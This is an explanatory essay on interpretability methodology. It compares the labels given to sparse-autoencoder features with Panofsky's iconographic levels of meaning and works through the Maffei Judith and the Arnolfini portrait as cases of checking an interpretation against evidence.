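# Surface, conventional and contextual meaning in the labels given to neural network features

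## Three levels of meaning, and how a feature gets its name

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. When they find a part of a network, or a pattern of activity across many parts, that seems to respond to one kind of thing, they call it a feature and give it a short label such as "Spider-Man", "reasoning" or "deception". Some labels imply more than others. A label may imply only that the feature responds to a certain word or shape. It may imply that the feature responds to what people in some culture take that word or shape to stand for or, more ambitiously, to what someone means by using it on a particular occasion. Art historians have argued over much the same claims about pictures since the 1930s, mostly using terms they took from Erwin Panofsky (1892–1968).

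### The man who lifts his hat

Panofsky gave the fullest version of the method in 1955, in *Meaning in the Visual Arts*, using the example of an acquaintance who greets him in the street by lifting his hat. Strictly speaking, Panofsky sees only a change of detail in a pattern of colours, lines and volumes. When he recognises a gentleman lifting his hat, he has passed from form to what he calls factual meaning. From the way the man does it, he may also sense a good or bad mood, friendliness or hostility. He calls this expressional meaning, and sensing it takes some empathy. Panofsky groups the two as primary or natural meaning because both rest on everyday familiarity with people and things.

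Panofsky calls the gesture's meaning as a greeting its secondary or conventional meaning. The custom is peculiar to the West, and he traces it to armed men who took off their helmets to show that they came in peace. An ancient Greek could see the acquaintance lift his hat, and even notice his good mood, without realising that he was being polite. The acquaintance has to know the convention too, or he would have no reason to greet anybody this way.

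Finally, an experienced observer can infer something from the gesture about the man's century, nationality, class and way of looking at the world. One lifted hat is not nearly enough for a portrait of him, which requires many similar observations and a general knowledge of his period and background. Panofsky calls this level of meaning intrinsic and places it "above the sphere of conscious volition".

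In pictures, each of the three kinds of meaning has its own task. Pre-iconographical description identifies what is visible, such as thirteen men around a dinner table. Iconographical analysis connects these motifs with themes and stories, so that the thirteen men become the Last Supper and a man with a knife becomes Saint Bartholomew. Iconological interpretation treats the whole picture as evidence of something else, such as Leonardo's personality or the civilisation of the Italian High Renaissance. A mistake at one level can lead to mistakes at the levels above it. Panofsky notes that if the knife is actually a corkscrew, the man is not Bartholomew. He attached a historical check to each level, and he warned that the three levels are aspects of one thing and that the three operations merge in practice.

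Panofsky places the artist's conscious intention at the second level of meaning, not the third. To call a figure an image of Saint Bartholomew, he writes, implies that the artist consciously intended to represent Bartholomew. The third-level meaning that the iconologist looks for is often unknown to the artist and may even contradict what the artist wanted to express. In Panofsky's example, painters of the Nativity in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries often showed the Virgin kneeling before the Child instead of lying in bed, as they had before. They knew they were painting her on her knees, but Panofsky interprets the change as a sign of a new emotional attitude in the later Middle Ages, which no single painter need have had in mind.

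Panofsky renamed the levels several times, as Toropygina shows in *Iconologist in Cinematography. Fantasia and Style as Seen by E. Panofsky* by comparing versions of his summary table. The first version, from a Kiel lecture published in 1932, listed phenomenal meaning, content meaning, and documentary or essential meaning, and did not use the word "iconology". In 1939 he added a column naming what the interpreter does at each level. The third entry in that column was iconographic analysis "in a deeper sense", and he did not call it iconological until 1955.

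*On the Construction and Sources of Erwin Panofsky's Iconology* (Konečný, 2021) quotes the original German of the 1932 hat passage, in which the expression of the gesture may vary between friendliness, devotion, indifference and irony. This puts a man who lifts his hat in mockery in the expressional half of the first level, together with moods that he may not know he is showing. That seems wrong, because someone who greets ironically knows the convention and deliberately uses it to convey something other than respect. Panofsky's scheme has a level for what the gesture stands for and a level for what it reveals about the man, but none reserved for what he means by it on a particular occasion.

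Van Straten (1986), in *Panofsky and ICONCLASS*, later expanded Panofsky's three levels into four. Baroncini, Daquino and Tomasi (2021), in *Modelling Art Interpretation and Meaning*, compared his scheme with several others and found that both he and Rudolf Wittkower had split Panofsky's third level into further meanings the artist intended, which stay at the third level, and meanings the artist did not intend, which form the fourth. Van Straten attributes the unintended meanings to the influence of the surrounding culture, and Wittkower to the artist's own character. The suicide of Lucretia, for example, is a second-level subject, and the moral virtue it traditionally symbolises is a third-level meaning in the new scheme. An example of the fourth level is Aby Warburg's work on Ghirlandaio's frescoes in the Sassetti Chapel in Florence, which connected the portraits of contemporaries in a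 sacred scene with the Florentine habit of offering portraits as votive gifts. Baroncini and her co-authors admit that they could not always tell the third level from the fourth, since the difference depends on what a long-dead artist intended.

### Four kinds of meaning

For labels on network features it helps to give the ironic greeter a place of his own. That makes four kinds of meaning.

| Kind of meaning | What it is | In the lifted hat | In Panofsky's scheme |
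|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | what an observer can identify from form alone | a man raises his hat | first level, factual part |
| Conventional | what a community takes a sign to stand for | a polite greeting | second level |
| Contextual | what the maker or speaker is conveying with the sign on this occasion | respect, or mockery | no level of its own |
| Symptomatic | what a work or act reveals about its culture without anyone intending it | a twentieth-century Western upbringing | third level |

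In a painting of a man with arrows in his body, the man and the arrows are the surface meaning, and his identity as Saint Sebastian is the conventional meaning. In a text, the surface meaning can be just the presence of the word "wait". People mostly use signs for what the signs stand for, so conventional and contextual meaning usually coincide and are hard to tell apart by looking at examples. A contextual label on a feature is a claim that its activity rises when the writer of a text or the maker of an image is conveying a certain thing, but it does not imply that the network itself means anything.

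### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function (often one that turns negative totals into zero) and passes on a single number, its activation. A network has many layers of neurons, and training adjusts their weights over a very large number of examples until the outputs are right. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works on text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token it holds a long list of numbers that each layer revises in turn. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but they come unlabeled.

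Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that most single neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated things, rather than to one thing such as clowns or legal contracts. The usual explanation is that the model has more things to represent than it has dimensions, a dimension being one number in the list. It therefore represents each thing as a pattern over many neurons at once, and each pattern is a direction in the space of possible activity. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It causes interference, because activity along one direction also registers faintly along others.

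Grindrod defines features as activation patterns that can be interpreted. This implies that a good name exists for every feature, so "feature" here refers more loosely to any neuron or direction that researchers treat as one unit and try to name, whether or not a name fits.

To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder or SAE, on recordings of the first one's activity. Its task sounds pointless, because it has to output the same list of numbers that went in. In between, though, the numbers pass through a single hidden layer that may be tens of thousands or even millions of neurons wide, and training penalises the SAE for using much of that layer at once. Write *x* for the recorded list of numbers, *f*₁ to *f*ₘ for the activations of the hidden neurons (none of them negative), and *d*₁ to *d*ₘ for the direction that belongs to each hidden neuron. The SAE's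 reconstruction of *x* is x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, where *b* is a fixed offset, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the SAE can rebuild some *x* in two ways: with many hidden neurons whose activations add up to 30, leaving an error of 1, or with a handful adding up to 12, leaving an error of 1.5. If λ is 0.1, the first way costs 4 and the second 2.7, so training favours the handful. If λ is 0.01 the costs are 1.3 and 1.62, and the crowd wins. (Designers also have to control the lengths of the directions, or the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking every *f* and lengthening every *d*.)

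When this works, the SAE represents the model's activity on each token as a few active features out of a very long list, and many of those features are easier to interpret than single neurons. But no term in the formula concerns meaning, so each feature comes out with only a number, such as 20,417, and somebody still has to name it.

### Labels written by a model

Because there are millions of features, another language model usually writes the labels. OpenAI researchers published the best-known version of this procedure in 2023, and most automatic labelling since then has followed the same outline. The researchers first run the network over a large body of text, record a feature's activation on every token, and keep the passages where it is highest. They then show these passages to a language model, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description of what they have in common,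 which becomes the feature's label.

Then comes the test. A language model receives the label, and passages without their activations, and has to predict how active the feature will be on each token, say on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activations *a*:

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means predictions and activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the label is no help. In some variants the model only has to identify which passages activate the feature. Either way, the score depends heavily on which passages are in the test. Researchers typically mix passages that activate the feature strongly with passages drawn at random.

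An invented feature shows where this leaves the four kinds of meaning. Suppose its top passages are these, with one activation for each to keep things simple:

- "Mr Pell lifted his hat to the widow at the gate." (9)
- "The doctor raised his hat and wished the ladies good morning." (8)
- "He took off his hat to her, and she nodded." (8)
- "The old schoolmaster came by, and every man on the bench lifted his hat." (7)

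On four random passages about tax law and football, the activation is 0. One labelling model might produce "someone raises or takes off a hat", which is a surface label. Another might produce "gestures of greeting", which is conventional, and a third "a person shows respect for someone", which is contextual. With any of these labels, the predicting model will predict 10 for each of the four hat passages and 0 for the rest, so all three labels score 0.99. Even a symptomatic label such as "English fiction of the nineteenth century" would score about as well.

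More passages of the same sort would not help. What would help is a passage on which the labels lead to different predictions:

| Passage | Real activation | Prediction from "hat" | from "greeting" | from "respect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He took off his hat and hung it on the nail." | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "The two women bowed and asked after each other's children." | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| "He lifted his hat to the man he had ruined, and smirked." | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
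| "She turned off the radio so that her father could finish his story." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When these four are added to the original eight, the hat label still scores 0.99, but the greeting label drops to 0.66 and the respect label to 0.33. If the real activations had been 0, 8, 0 and 8, the hat and respect labels would have swapped scores. The hat is a cue, which here means something that often accompanies a meaning but can occur without it. A crossed test varies the cue and the meaning independently, so that each occurs with and without the other.

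The ordinary procedure is unlikely to produce one, because random text rarely mentions hats. Some labelling methods also sample passages that activate the feature only weakly, and these may occasionally include a hat on a nail, but a mocking greeting is rare enough that someone would probably have to write it on purpose.

### Steering

The activations show what triggers a feature. To see how the feature affects the model's output, researchers steer the model by raising or lowering the feature as it runs, then compare the resulting text. For an SAE feature, they add a multiple of its direction *d* to the model's activity or fix *f* at a chosen value. If the text changes as one would expect from the label, the feature evidently has some causal connection with that subject, which a list of top passages cannot establish.

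Grindrod notes that researchers have to push the feature to a level it would not usually reach to get a noticeable effect, and that doing so often breaks the model. Raising a feature may also fail to show which kind of meaning it has. If researchers raise the invented feature while the model is telling a story about a railway journey, gentlemen on the platform may begin lifting their hats to ladies. That scene includes a hat, a greeting and a show of respect, so it again supports all three labels equally. It would be more informative if the characters became courteous and nobody had a hat.

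### Earlier uses of Panofsky's levels

Cataloguers have used these levels for decades, because someone looking for Saint Sebastian will struggle to find a picture indexed only as "man". Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, report that Sara Shatford applied the levels to image indexing in 1986 and that Jaimes and Chang did so again in 1999. They add that the captions in image-description datasets typically cover only the first two levels. The Dutch classification system ICONCLASS is based on the same levels. Grund (1993), in *ICONCLASS. On Subject Analysis of Iconographic Representations of Works of Art*, points out that without its divisions for history, the Bible, literature and myth, an indexer could enter a Last Supper only under the code for celebration meals and banquets.

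The closest parallel to feature labels comes from databases of art. ICON is an ontology, a formal vocabulary for structuring data, with a separate kind of statement for each of Panofsky's levels. Baroncini, Daquino and Tomasi (2023), in *Are domain-specific theoretical approaches valuable for the application of new computational methods?*, used it to record interpretations of about 400 artworks, most of them Panofsky's own. Sartini (2024), in *IICONGRAPH*, used it to reorganize data from Wikidata, an open database that had more than 372,000 statements about what paintings depict. Wikidata uses a single property, "depicts", whether the thing depicted is a tree, a saint or a cultural value, and a list of feature labels likewise doesn't separate the levels.

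Sartini's solution was to link the depicted objects to a collection of symbols and their meanings in various cultures, which produced more than three million symbolic interpretations, around twenty per painting. For instance, a cat may symbolise divinity from an Egyptian point of view. Sartini says openly that such inferences ignore what the artist intended. They give conventional meanings but no evidence for contextual ones, and a reader who took them for the painters' intentions would be wrong most of the time.

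Spratt (2018) applied Panofsky's stages to neural networks in *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks*. She looked at two programs that visualise how networks classify images and placed what they reveal at the pre-iconographic stage. Google's DeepDream generated dumbbells with an arm attached, because the training photographs so often showed a weightlifter's arm too. The other program labelled El Greco's *Christ Healing the Blind* a carousel. This seems a fair judgement of the image classifiers of the time, though those programs had learned mainly from photographs of the contemporary world, and Spratt thought that training on art-historical images would be worth trying. The judgement leaves open what a network might learn from captions and other text.

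Cataloguers use the three levels to describe pictures, and Spratt used them to describe what a whole program does. This report proposes grading the labels of individual features by the kind of meaning they claim, and requiring different evidence for each kind, which is not an established method in interpretability research.

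## Judith or Salome: how Panofsky checked an identification

A picture by the seventeenth-century Venetian painter Francesco Maffei shows a young woman with a sword in one hand and a dish holding a man's severed head in the other. Giuseppe Fiocco published it in 1929 as Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Everyone agrees on the surface meaning, but Panofsky thought Fiocco had misidentified the woman, and he used the case to show how an art historian can check a conventional meaning.

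Art historians call an object that identifies a figure by convention an attribute. Here the sword is Judith's attribute and the dish is Salome's. In the Gospels, Salome asks for John's head and receives it on a dish, but she does not behead him herself. In the Book of Judith, Judith seduces Holofernes, the general besieging her city, then cuts off his head herself and puts it in a sack. Neither story explains both objects. Panofsky writes that the two texts apply "with equal right and equal inconsistency", and that anyone who relied on them alone would be at a loss.

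### What earlier painters had done

So he looked for pictures from before Maffei that showed Judith with a dish or Salome with a sword, and in which something else, such as Judith's maid or Salome's parents, established who the woman was. He found several sixteenth-century Judiths with a dish, from Germany and northern Italy, and no Salome with a sword. One of the earliest of these Judiths, from around 1530, is by an anonymous painter related to Hans Baldung Grien. A Berlin museum had listed another, ascribed to Romanino, as a Salome despite the maid, a sleeping soldier and a city in the background. Panofsky also cites a Judith by Bernardo Strozzi, who worked in Venice at about the same time as Maffei. He called an established way of showing a subject a type. There was a type of Judith with a dish but none of Salome with a sword, so he concluded that Maffei's woman is Judith.

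He then asked why painters had moved the dish from Salome's story to Judith's but had not moved the sword from Judith's to Salome's. The sword was an honourable attribute that Judith shared with many martyrs and with virtues such as Justice and Fortitude, so it would have been improper to give it to a "lascivious girl". In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, artists also began to show John's head on a dish by itself, apart from the rest of Salome's story, as an image for private devotion. These images were especially popular in northern Europe and northern Italy, where people came to associate any beheaded man's head with a dish. This made it easy for a painter to replace Judith's sack with a dish.

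Panofsky's explanation of the dish is better supported than his explanation of the sword, because the devotional images survive and come from the same regions as the pictures of Judith with a dish. His explanation of the sword depends on what painters would have thought improper, and he cites no painter on that. Still, having a reason why painters would not give Salome a sword makes it less likely that such pictures are missing by accident.

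Baroncini and colleagues found that existing vocabularies for art databases could not distinguish an attribute that identifies a subject from one that is merely relevant to it, and they proposed a special property for identifying attributes. On Panofsky's reading, this property would apply to the sword in Maffei's painting, which identifies the woman, but not to the dish.

### Later views of the painting

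The picture is now in the Pinacoteca di Faenza as *Judith with the Head of Holofernes*, though the museum's online entry describes the subject as ambiguous and allows that it may be an anomalous Salome. The museum prefers Judith because the woman's hand is on the hilt of the sword, which suggests she took part in the beheading. It also knows of no Salome with a sword, and it lists Judiths with a basin that Panofsky did not, including one by Fede Galizia and one from the workshop of Padovanino. These new examples modestly support Panofsky because they are all Judiths, as he would have predicted.

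The maid is a less reliable sign of Judith than Panofsky assumed. Giardino, writing about Caravaggio, says that an old servant traditionally distinguished Judith from Salome, but that Caravaggio gave Salome one as well. So by the time Maffei painted his picture, around 1650, a maid alone was no longer enough to identify Judith with certainty. Panofsky's argument probably still holds, because most of his examples are older than Caravaggio's work and the Romanino also includes the soldier and the city.

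Melville (1999), in *Attachments of Art History*, accepts that the woman is Judith but doubts that this mattered much to the painter. Experts have attributed the picture to Tiepolo, Johann Liss, Giulio Carpioni and Strozzi, among others, and Paola Rossi reattributed it to Maffei only in 1991. Melville considers what would follow if Strozzi had painted it. Strozzi painted several Davids with the head of Goliath, Salomes with the head of John and Judiths with the head of Holofernes, and he seems to have been more interested in decapitation than in the identities of the figures. If so, the firm distinction between Judith and Salome might be Panofsky's own, and the painter might have seen little difference between them beyond their names.

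If Strozzi were the painter, the identification would be safer, because he had painted another Judith with a dish. But, as with Saint Bartholomew, Panofsky's identification implies that the painter meant to represent Judith, and Melville shows how little such an intention may involve. A painter can follow the type for Judith while being interested mainly in the severed head. The history of types is good evidence for the conventional meaning of Maffei's picture but much weaker evidence for its contextual meaning.

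### The argument in numbers

Panofsky's reasoning can be written as a comparison of likelihoods. Let *E* be the evidence, a woman with a man's severed head, a sword and a dish. Then:

P(Judith | E) / P(Salome | E) = [P(Judith) / P(Salome)] × [P(E | Judith) / P(E | Salome)]

The left side is the odds that the woman is Judith, given what is in the picture. The first factor on the right compares how common pictures of each woman were, and the second compares how often those pictures include both a sword and a dish.

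Suppose that 1,000 Judiths and 1,000 Salomes survive from the right period and region, all of them with a severed head and none of them in dispute. The numbers in this table are invented:

| What she has | Judith | Salome |
|---|---|---|
| Sword only | 870 | 0 |
| Dish only | 10 | 949 |
| Sword and dish | 30 | 1 |
| Neither | 90 | 50 |

Of the Salomes, 950 have a dish, against 40 of the Judiths, so someone who noticed only the dish in Maffei's picture would call the woman Salome, at odds of about 24 to 1. Including the sword changes the odds to 30 to 1 for Judith, because a sword and a dish appear together in 3 per cent of Judiths, which is rare but thirty times as often as in Salomes. If painters had chosen Salome twice as often as Judith, the odds would still be 15 to 1 for Judith.

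When there is no sword, the same table favours Salome by 949 to 10. The Galleria Borghese's curators reason similarly about its *Salome with the Head of John the Baptist*. They take the metal plate under the head as a sign of Salome and note that Judith usually has a sword.

The real argument is vulnerable in the Salome column, because neither Panofsky nor the Faenza museum says how many Salomes were examined. If 6 per cent of all Salomes had a sword and a dish, twice the invented figure for Judith, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in twenty. With a sample of 1,000, the chance of finding none would be about the same if only 0.3 per cent had both. The strength of "I know of no example" as evidence therefore depends on how many Salomes were examined.

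Labels for network features need the same comparison. In the invented hat example, the four original passages did not change the relative odds of the labels, but the hat on the nail did.

### A child and a city in mid-air

Panofsky argues that even recognising a sword or a dish needs some historical check. His example is Rogier van der Weyden's fifteenth-century Bladelin altarpiece in Berlin, in which the three Magi see a small child in the sky. Even a description that didn't name the Magi or Jesus would have to mention that the child is an apparition. The golden rays around him are not enough to show this, since painters of the Nativity often gave similar rays to an infant who is really there. His pose doesn't show it either, because it would be the same if he were sitting on a pillow on the ground, and Panofsky thinks it highly probable that Rogier worked from a drawing of a child doing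 just that. The only good reason to call the child an apparition is that he is in mid-air with nothing to hold him up.

In hundreds of other pictures, though, people and things hang in empty space without being apparitions. Panofsky's example is a miniature from around the year 1000 in the Gospels of Otto III, a manuscript now in Munich. It shows the real city of Nain, where Jesus raised a young man from the dead, in the middle of an empty space, while the figures in the scene stand on solid ground. For a painter of that time, empty space was an abstract background in which things could not fall, so the picture does not show magic holding the city up, as an inexperienced viewer might think. The base of the towers forms an odd semicircle, from which Panofsky infers that the city stood on hills in an earlier, more realistic picture that the miniaturist adapted.

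Both the child and the city can therefore be correctly described as "an object with nothing drawn beneath it", but only the child is "a floating object". Rogier's style is realistic enough that an ordinary child would need a support, so the lack of one is evidence of an apparition. In the miniature, it is almost no evidence. Viewers who know both styles adjust for this in a fraction of a second, so they believe they are simply describing what they see.

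### The three correctives

Each level of Panofsky's scheme has its own check, which he calls a corrective. All three are histories of how people in different periods expressed things:

| Task | What the interpreter starts from | Corrective | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing what is visible | practical experience | history of style | how forms expressed objects and events |
| Identifying the subject | knowledge of literary sources | history of types | how objects and events expressed themes and concepts |
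| Interpreting the work as a symptom | "synthetic intuition" | history of cultural symptoms | how themes and concepts expressed basic tendencies of the human mind |

Panofsky thinks practical experience is indispensable and sufficient as material for describing a work, but does not guarantee that the description is right. He thinks the same of literary knowledge for identifying a subject. At the third level, no text fits the basic attitude of a period the way John 13:21 and the verses after it fit a picture of the Last Supper. The interpreter needs something like a diagnostician's ability, and Panofsky admits that a talented layman may have more of it than a learned scholar. Because this intuition depends on the interpreter's own psychology and outlook, he thinks it needs checking more than anything else does. He says the art historian should compare the supposed meaning of a work with that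 of as many related political, religious, poetic or philosophical documents as possible.

The correctives date from the 1932 version of the method. Toropygina reports that its table set an "objective corrective" beside each subjective source of interpretation. Jetter (2021) explains in *Unknown Premises of Iconology* that Panofsky introduced them to guard against arbitrary readings. He had reason to worry about such readings, since, as Melville points out, he also quoted with approval in the 1932 essay Martin Heidegger's remark that every interpretation has to use violence to get from words what they "intend to say". The English version omitted this quotation.

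### Is the method circular?

The history of style is supposed to correct the interpretation of individual works, but historians can only build up that history by interpreting individual works. Panofsky raises this objection in a footnote and concedes that this is a circle, "though not a vicious, but a methodical one". He replies that a single observation becomes a fact only when it fits with similar observations into a series that makes sense. The historian can then use the series to check the next observation. If the new observation cannot be made to fit, and the historian has ruled out a mistake, the account of the series has to change. Panofsky applies this to all three correctives and holds that natural science works the same way.

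For this he refers readers to the philosopher and art historian Edgar Wind. Niklas explains in *The Anticipated Past in Historical Inquiry* that Wind, in his essay on history and natural science, treats documents as instruments with which historians intrude into the past. The historian asks how the past will look in light of new evidence or reconsidered old evidence.

Panofsky's argument about the Maffei painting would be viciously circular if he had counted every woman with a sword and a severed head as Judith and then concluded that no Salome has a sword. No picture could count against that conclusion. Instead, he counts only pictures in which other details identify the woman. In the Romanino in Berlin, the maid, the soldier and the city identify her as Judith, and would do so even if she held no sword. A picture of Salome with her parents and a sword could still prove him wrong.

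Panofsky's rule has a loophole. It asks for a new account of the series only "if an error proves to be impossible", and a historian who is fond of the old account can nearly always suspect an error. Other kinds of evidence therefore help. Scholars have had a similar dispute over Titian's painting of a woman with a severed head, in the Doria Pamphilj gallery in Rome. Some argue that she is Judith, and others that the picture has no definable subject. Reed (2019), in *Decapitation, Devotion, and Desire in Titian's Salome*, finds that early documents overwhelmingly favour Salome, both as the subject Titian intended and as the one people recognised at the time. Such documents are also evidence of contextual meaning, which comparison with other pictures can reveal only indirectly. For Maffei's painting, however, the earliest owner the Pinacoteca di Faenza names is a nineteenth-century photographer.

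Jetter accepts the use of historical documents, but she doubts that they can recover the meaning a work had when it was made, as Panofsky wanted. Anyone who believes they can, she argues, must assume that human nature and perception stay the same through history. She also argues that his model contradicts itself, and suggests that interpretation may always add something to a work's meaning. This is a serious problem for the third corrective, because the intuition that produces an interpretation also influences which documents seem to support it. It is much less of a problem for identifying Judith, which depends mainly on which women earlier painters had shown with a dish and which with a sword.

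## The Arnolfini portrait: when interpreters find too much meaning

Panofsky could identify Maffei's Judith by comparing her with a series of similar pictures. He had much less evidence for Jan van Eyck's double portrait of 1434, now in the National Gallery in London, and his interpretation of it is among his most famous and most disputed. The portrait shows a man in a fur-edged gown and a woman in a green dress standing in a well-furnished room. He holds her right hand in his left and raises his own right hand. A single candle burns in the chandelier, although it is daytime. A small dog stands at the couple's feet, and a pair of pattens, or wooden overshoes, lies on the floor to one side. A convex mirror on the back wall reflects the couple from behind and two more people in the doorway. Van Eyck painted the Latin for "Jan van Eyck was here" and the year above the mirror.

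### A marriage certificate in paint

Panofsky (1934), in *Jan van Eyck's Arnolfini Portrait*, argues that the couple are Giovanni Arnolfini, a merchant from Lucca who had settled in Bruges, and Giovanna Cenami, and that they are marrying. Until 1563 the Catholic Church recognised a marriage as valid without a priest or witnesses if the couple expressed their consent in words and actions. This caused trouble when one of them later denied the marriage. In Nuremberg, for example, Sigmund Stromer claimed that a young woman was his wife because they had secretly joined hands. She denied it, the bishop of Bamberg found the marriage unproven, and she married somebody else. A couple might therefore want a record, and Panofsky thought these two had special reason to, since neither had relatives in Bruges. He called the portrait a "pictorial marriage certificate", which van Eyck signed both as its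 painter and as a witness.

Panofsky supported this with a French miniature of about 1323, in which David marries Michal with the same two gestures, a raised forearm and joined hands, and no priest. He also used a puzzling description by Marcus van Vaernewyck, a sixteenth-century writer who had never seen the portrait. Vaernewyck wrote that "Fides" had married the couple, and later authors took Fides to be a woman personifying Faith. Panofsky conjectured that there had been a Latin letter from Spain, where the picture then was, that it had said *per fidem*, meaning "by a marital oath", and that Vaernewyck had misunderstood it.

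Couples who were marrying joined their right hands, but the man in the portrait uses his left. Panofsky noticed this problem and explained it as artistic licence, because using the left hand let van Eyck avoid painting one arm across another and made the group more symmetrical.

If the scene is a wedding, the room is a nuptial chamber, and the things in it may have a meaning. Nobody needs a candle in daylight, so Panofsky connected it with the candles people used at oaths and weddings. A Saint Margaret carved on the back of a chair would be there because pregnant women prayed to her. He considered both objects attributes of a nuptial chamber, as a club is an attribute of Hercules. He wrote that the dog and the candle were also familiar symbols of faith, and that the pattens would probably have reminded a medieval viewer of God telling Moses to take off his shoes on holy ground. Since van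 Eyck had "disguised" these symbols as ordinary furniture, the idea became known as disguised symbolism.

Panofsky was cautious at first, and wrote that he "would not dare to assert" that viewers should think of such things consciously. He was bolder in *Early Netherlandish Painting* (1953), where he treated every object in the room as symbolic. He now took the mirror and the crystal beads to stand for the purity of the Virgin Mary, and the fruit by the window for innocence before the Fall.

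In the same book he set himself tests, which Writing About Art's *Iconographic Analysis* quotes. If any plant or piece of furniture could be a symbol, he asked, how can anyone decide where symbolism begins? He wanted the interpreter to check whether the symbol belongs to an established tradition of representation, whether definite texts or ideas current in the period support it, and whether it suits the painter's historical position and personal tendencies. He also appealed to common sense.

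Panofsky's own example of a symbol that passes is the pot of lilies in Robert Campin's Mérode Altarpiece, an Annunciation from about the same time as van Eyck's portrait. He wrote that the lilies could be just a nice bit of still life if we had only that picture, but they appear in hundreds of other Annunciations. There is no comparable series of pictures for the objects in the Arnolfini portrait. Panofsky described its subject, a man and a woman joining hands in a room, as unique in northern panel painting of the century.

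### Bedaux and Hall

In 1986, Jan Baptist Bedaux accepted that the painting contains symbols but rejected the idea that they are disguised. He connected the objects with marriage ritual, and even took the man's clothing as a symbol of a husband's power over his wife and his duty to protect her. In *Why Was Jan van Eyck here?*, Binstock (2017) finds two of Bedaux's objections contradictory. Bedaux held that van Eyck would not have hidden meanings from his contemporaries, but also that the objects are so natural that nobody can know whether they are symbols. The second objection is strong even without the first, because if a symbol looks exactly like an ordinary object, the evidence that it is a symbol has to come from outside the picture.

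Hall (1997), in *The Arnolfini Betrothal*, looked for that evidence in law books, marriage services, inventories and manuscripts. He agrees that the man is swearing an oath, but points out that canon law did not require one for a marriage. He also found no medieval source for "fides levata", Panofsky's term for the raised forearm. The painting lacks several things he would expect at a wedding, including the ring, the bridal crown and any official. Its date gives only the year, which would have been useless in a legal document.

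Hall thinks the couple are promising to marry later. An inventory of 1523/24 describes the man and woman as touching each other's hand, and touching hands was a way of sealing a betrothal. Hall's closest parallel is a miniature of about 1440 from a French manuscript of Boccaccio's *Decameron*. In it, a young man called Perdicone takes Lisa's right hand with his left and raises his right, as the man does in van Eyck's picture. This explains the man's awkward use of his left hand, since he needs his right one to swear.

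In Boccaccio's story Lisa and Perdicone marry with a ring, and the French translation follows the Italian closely, so Hall has to suppose that the illustrator of the miniature turned the wedding into a betrothal. He has some reason to, since another miniature in the manuscript shows a church wedding with the usual joining of right hands. But in the earlier manuscript that served as the model, the king beside the couple is holding the ring, so the same picture could also be used to support the wedding interpretation.

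Hall's treatment of the objects is more convincing:

- The dog. Dogs were everywhere in Flemish pictures and in life. Two of them fight over a bone in a miniature of the Last Supper, and the duke of Berry reportedly owned 1,500.
- The pattens. If people removed them on holy ground, the bridegroom and the godfather in Rogier van der Weyden's *Seven Sacraments* should not have theirs on. The duke of Burgundy and his courtiers wore elegant ones indoors, so Hall takes them as a sign of status.
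- The bed. Rich households displayed a hung bed in their main room. One writer at the Burgundian court described such a bed as one "where no one sleeps".
- The candle. Even tallow could cost four times as much as meat, and many painted chandeliers have one candle or none.

By the likelihood comparison used for Maffei's Judith, a dog is weak evidence of marital faith. If painters put a dog in 30 per cent of their pictures of faithful wives and in 30 per cent of other domestic scenes, finding one does not change the odds that the picture shows a faithful wife. Hall says that the symbol of marital faith rests on hardly any documentation, which is a little unfair, because the 1934 article cites a fourteenth-century text by Petrus Berchorius that interprets the dog as a faithful man.

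Hall also argues that viewers recognised symbols by their oddity, and that commonplace things need good documentary evidence before anyone calls them symbolic. A vase of lilies at the Annunciation, for example, would have struck a fifteenth-century viewer as odd, because real lilies do not bloom in March, when Christians believed the event took place. The rule is useful, but it also gives us a reason to reconsider the candle. Thrift explains why there is only one, but not why a thrifty household has lit it in broad daylight, and Hall concedes that it may have a meaning nobody has yet recovered.

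### A wedding in 1447

The most damaging evidence concerned the sitters. In 1997 Jacques Paviot published a document showing that Giovanni di Arrigo Arnolfini, the man Panofsky had in mind, married Giovanna Cenami in 1447. That was thirteen years after the portrait was painted, so it can't show their wedding, and it could show their betrothal only if they were engaged for all that time. Lorne Campbell used the discovery a year later in his National Gallery catalogue, *The Fifteenth Century Netherlandish Paintings*. According to Larry Silver's review for caa.reviews, Campbell found at least five Arnolfini living in Bruges, two of them called Giovanni, and thought the sitter was more likely to be the second Giovanni, Giovanni di Nicolao. Giovanni di Nicolao had married Costanza Trenta in 1426, but she was dead by 1433, and nobody has found evidence of a second wife.

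Campbell also had infrared images of the drawing under the paint. They show that van Eyck added the dog, the pattens, the oranges, the beads and the chandelier late in the work. This weakens the idea that he planned the room as a nuptial chamber from the start. But a painter can add a symbol late as easily as a decoration, so the images don't settle whether he meant anything by these objects.

Campbell compared the raised hand to gestures of greeting in other pictures. In the National Gallery's description on Art UK's page *Portrait of Giovanni(?) Arnolfini and his Wife*, the man also appears to be greeting someone, and one of the two men reflected in the mirror is raising an arm too. Silver objects that Campbell never explains why a man greeting visitors would be holding his wife's hand.

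Others have kept looking for an event in the portrait. TheCollector's *The Arnolfini Portrait* summarises Margaret Koster's 2003 proposal that the woman is already dead and the man is clinging to her hand as she slips away. Costanza's death by 1433 would fit this reading well. Binstock prefers to identify the couple as Giovanni di Arrigo and an earlier wife, Helene, whom Laura Galoppini had suggested in 2009. Binstock also revives Peter Schabacker's 1972 theory that the left hand indicates a morganatic marriage, one with a bride of lower rank.

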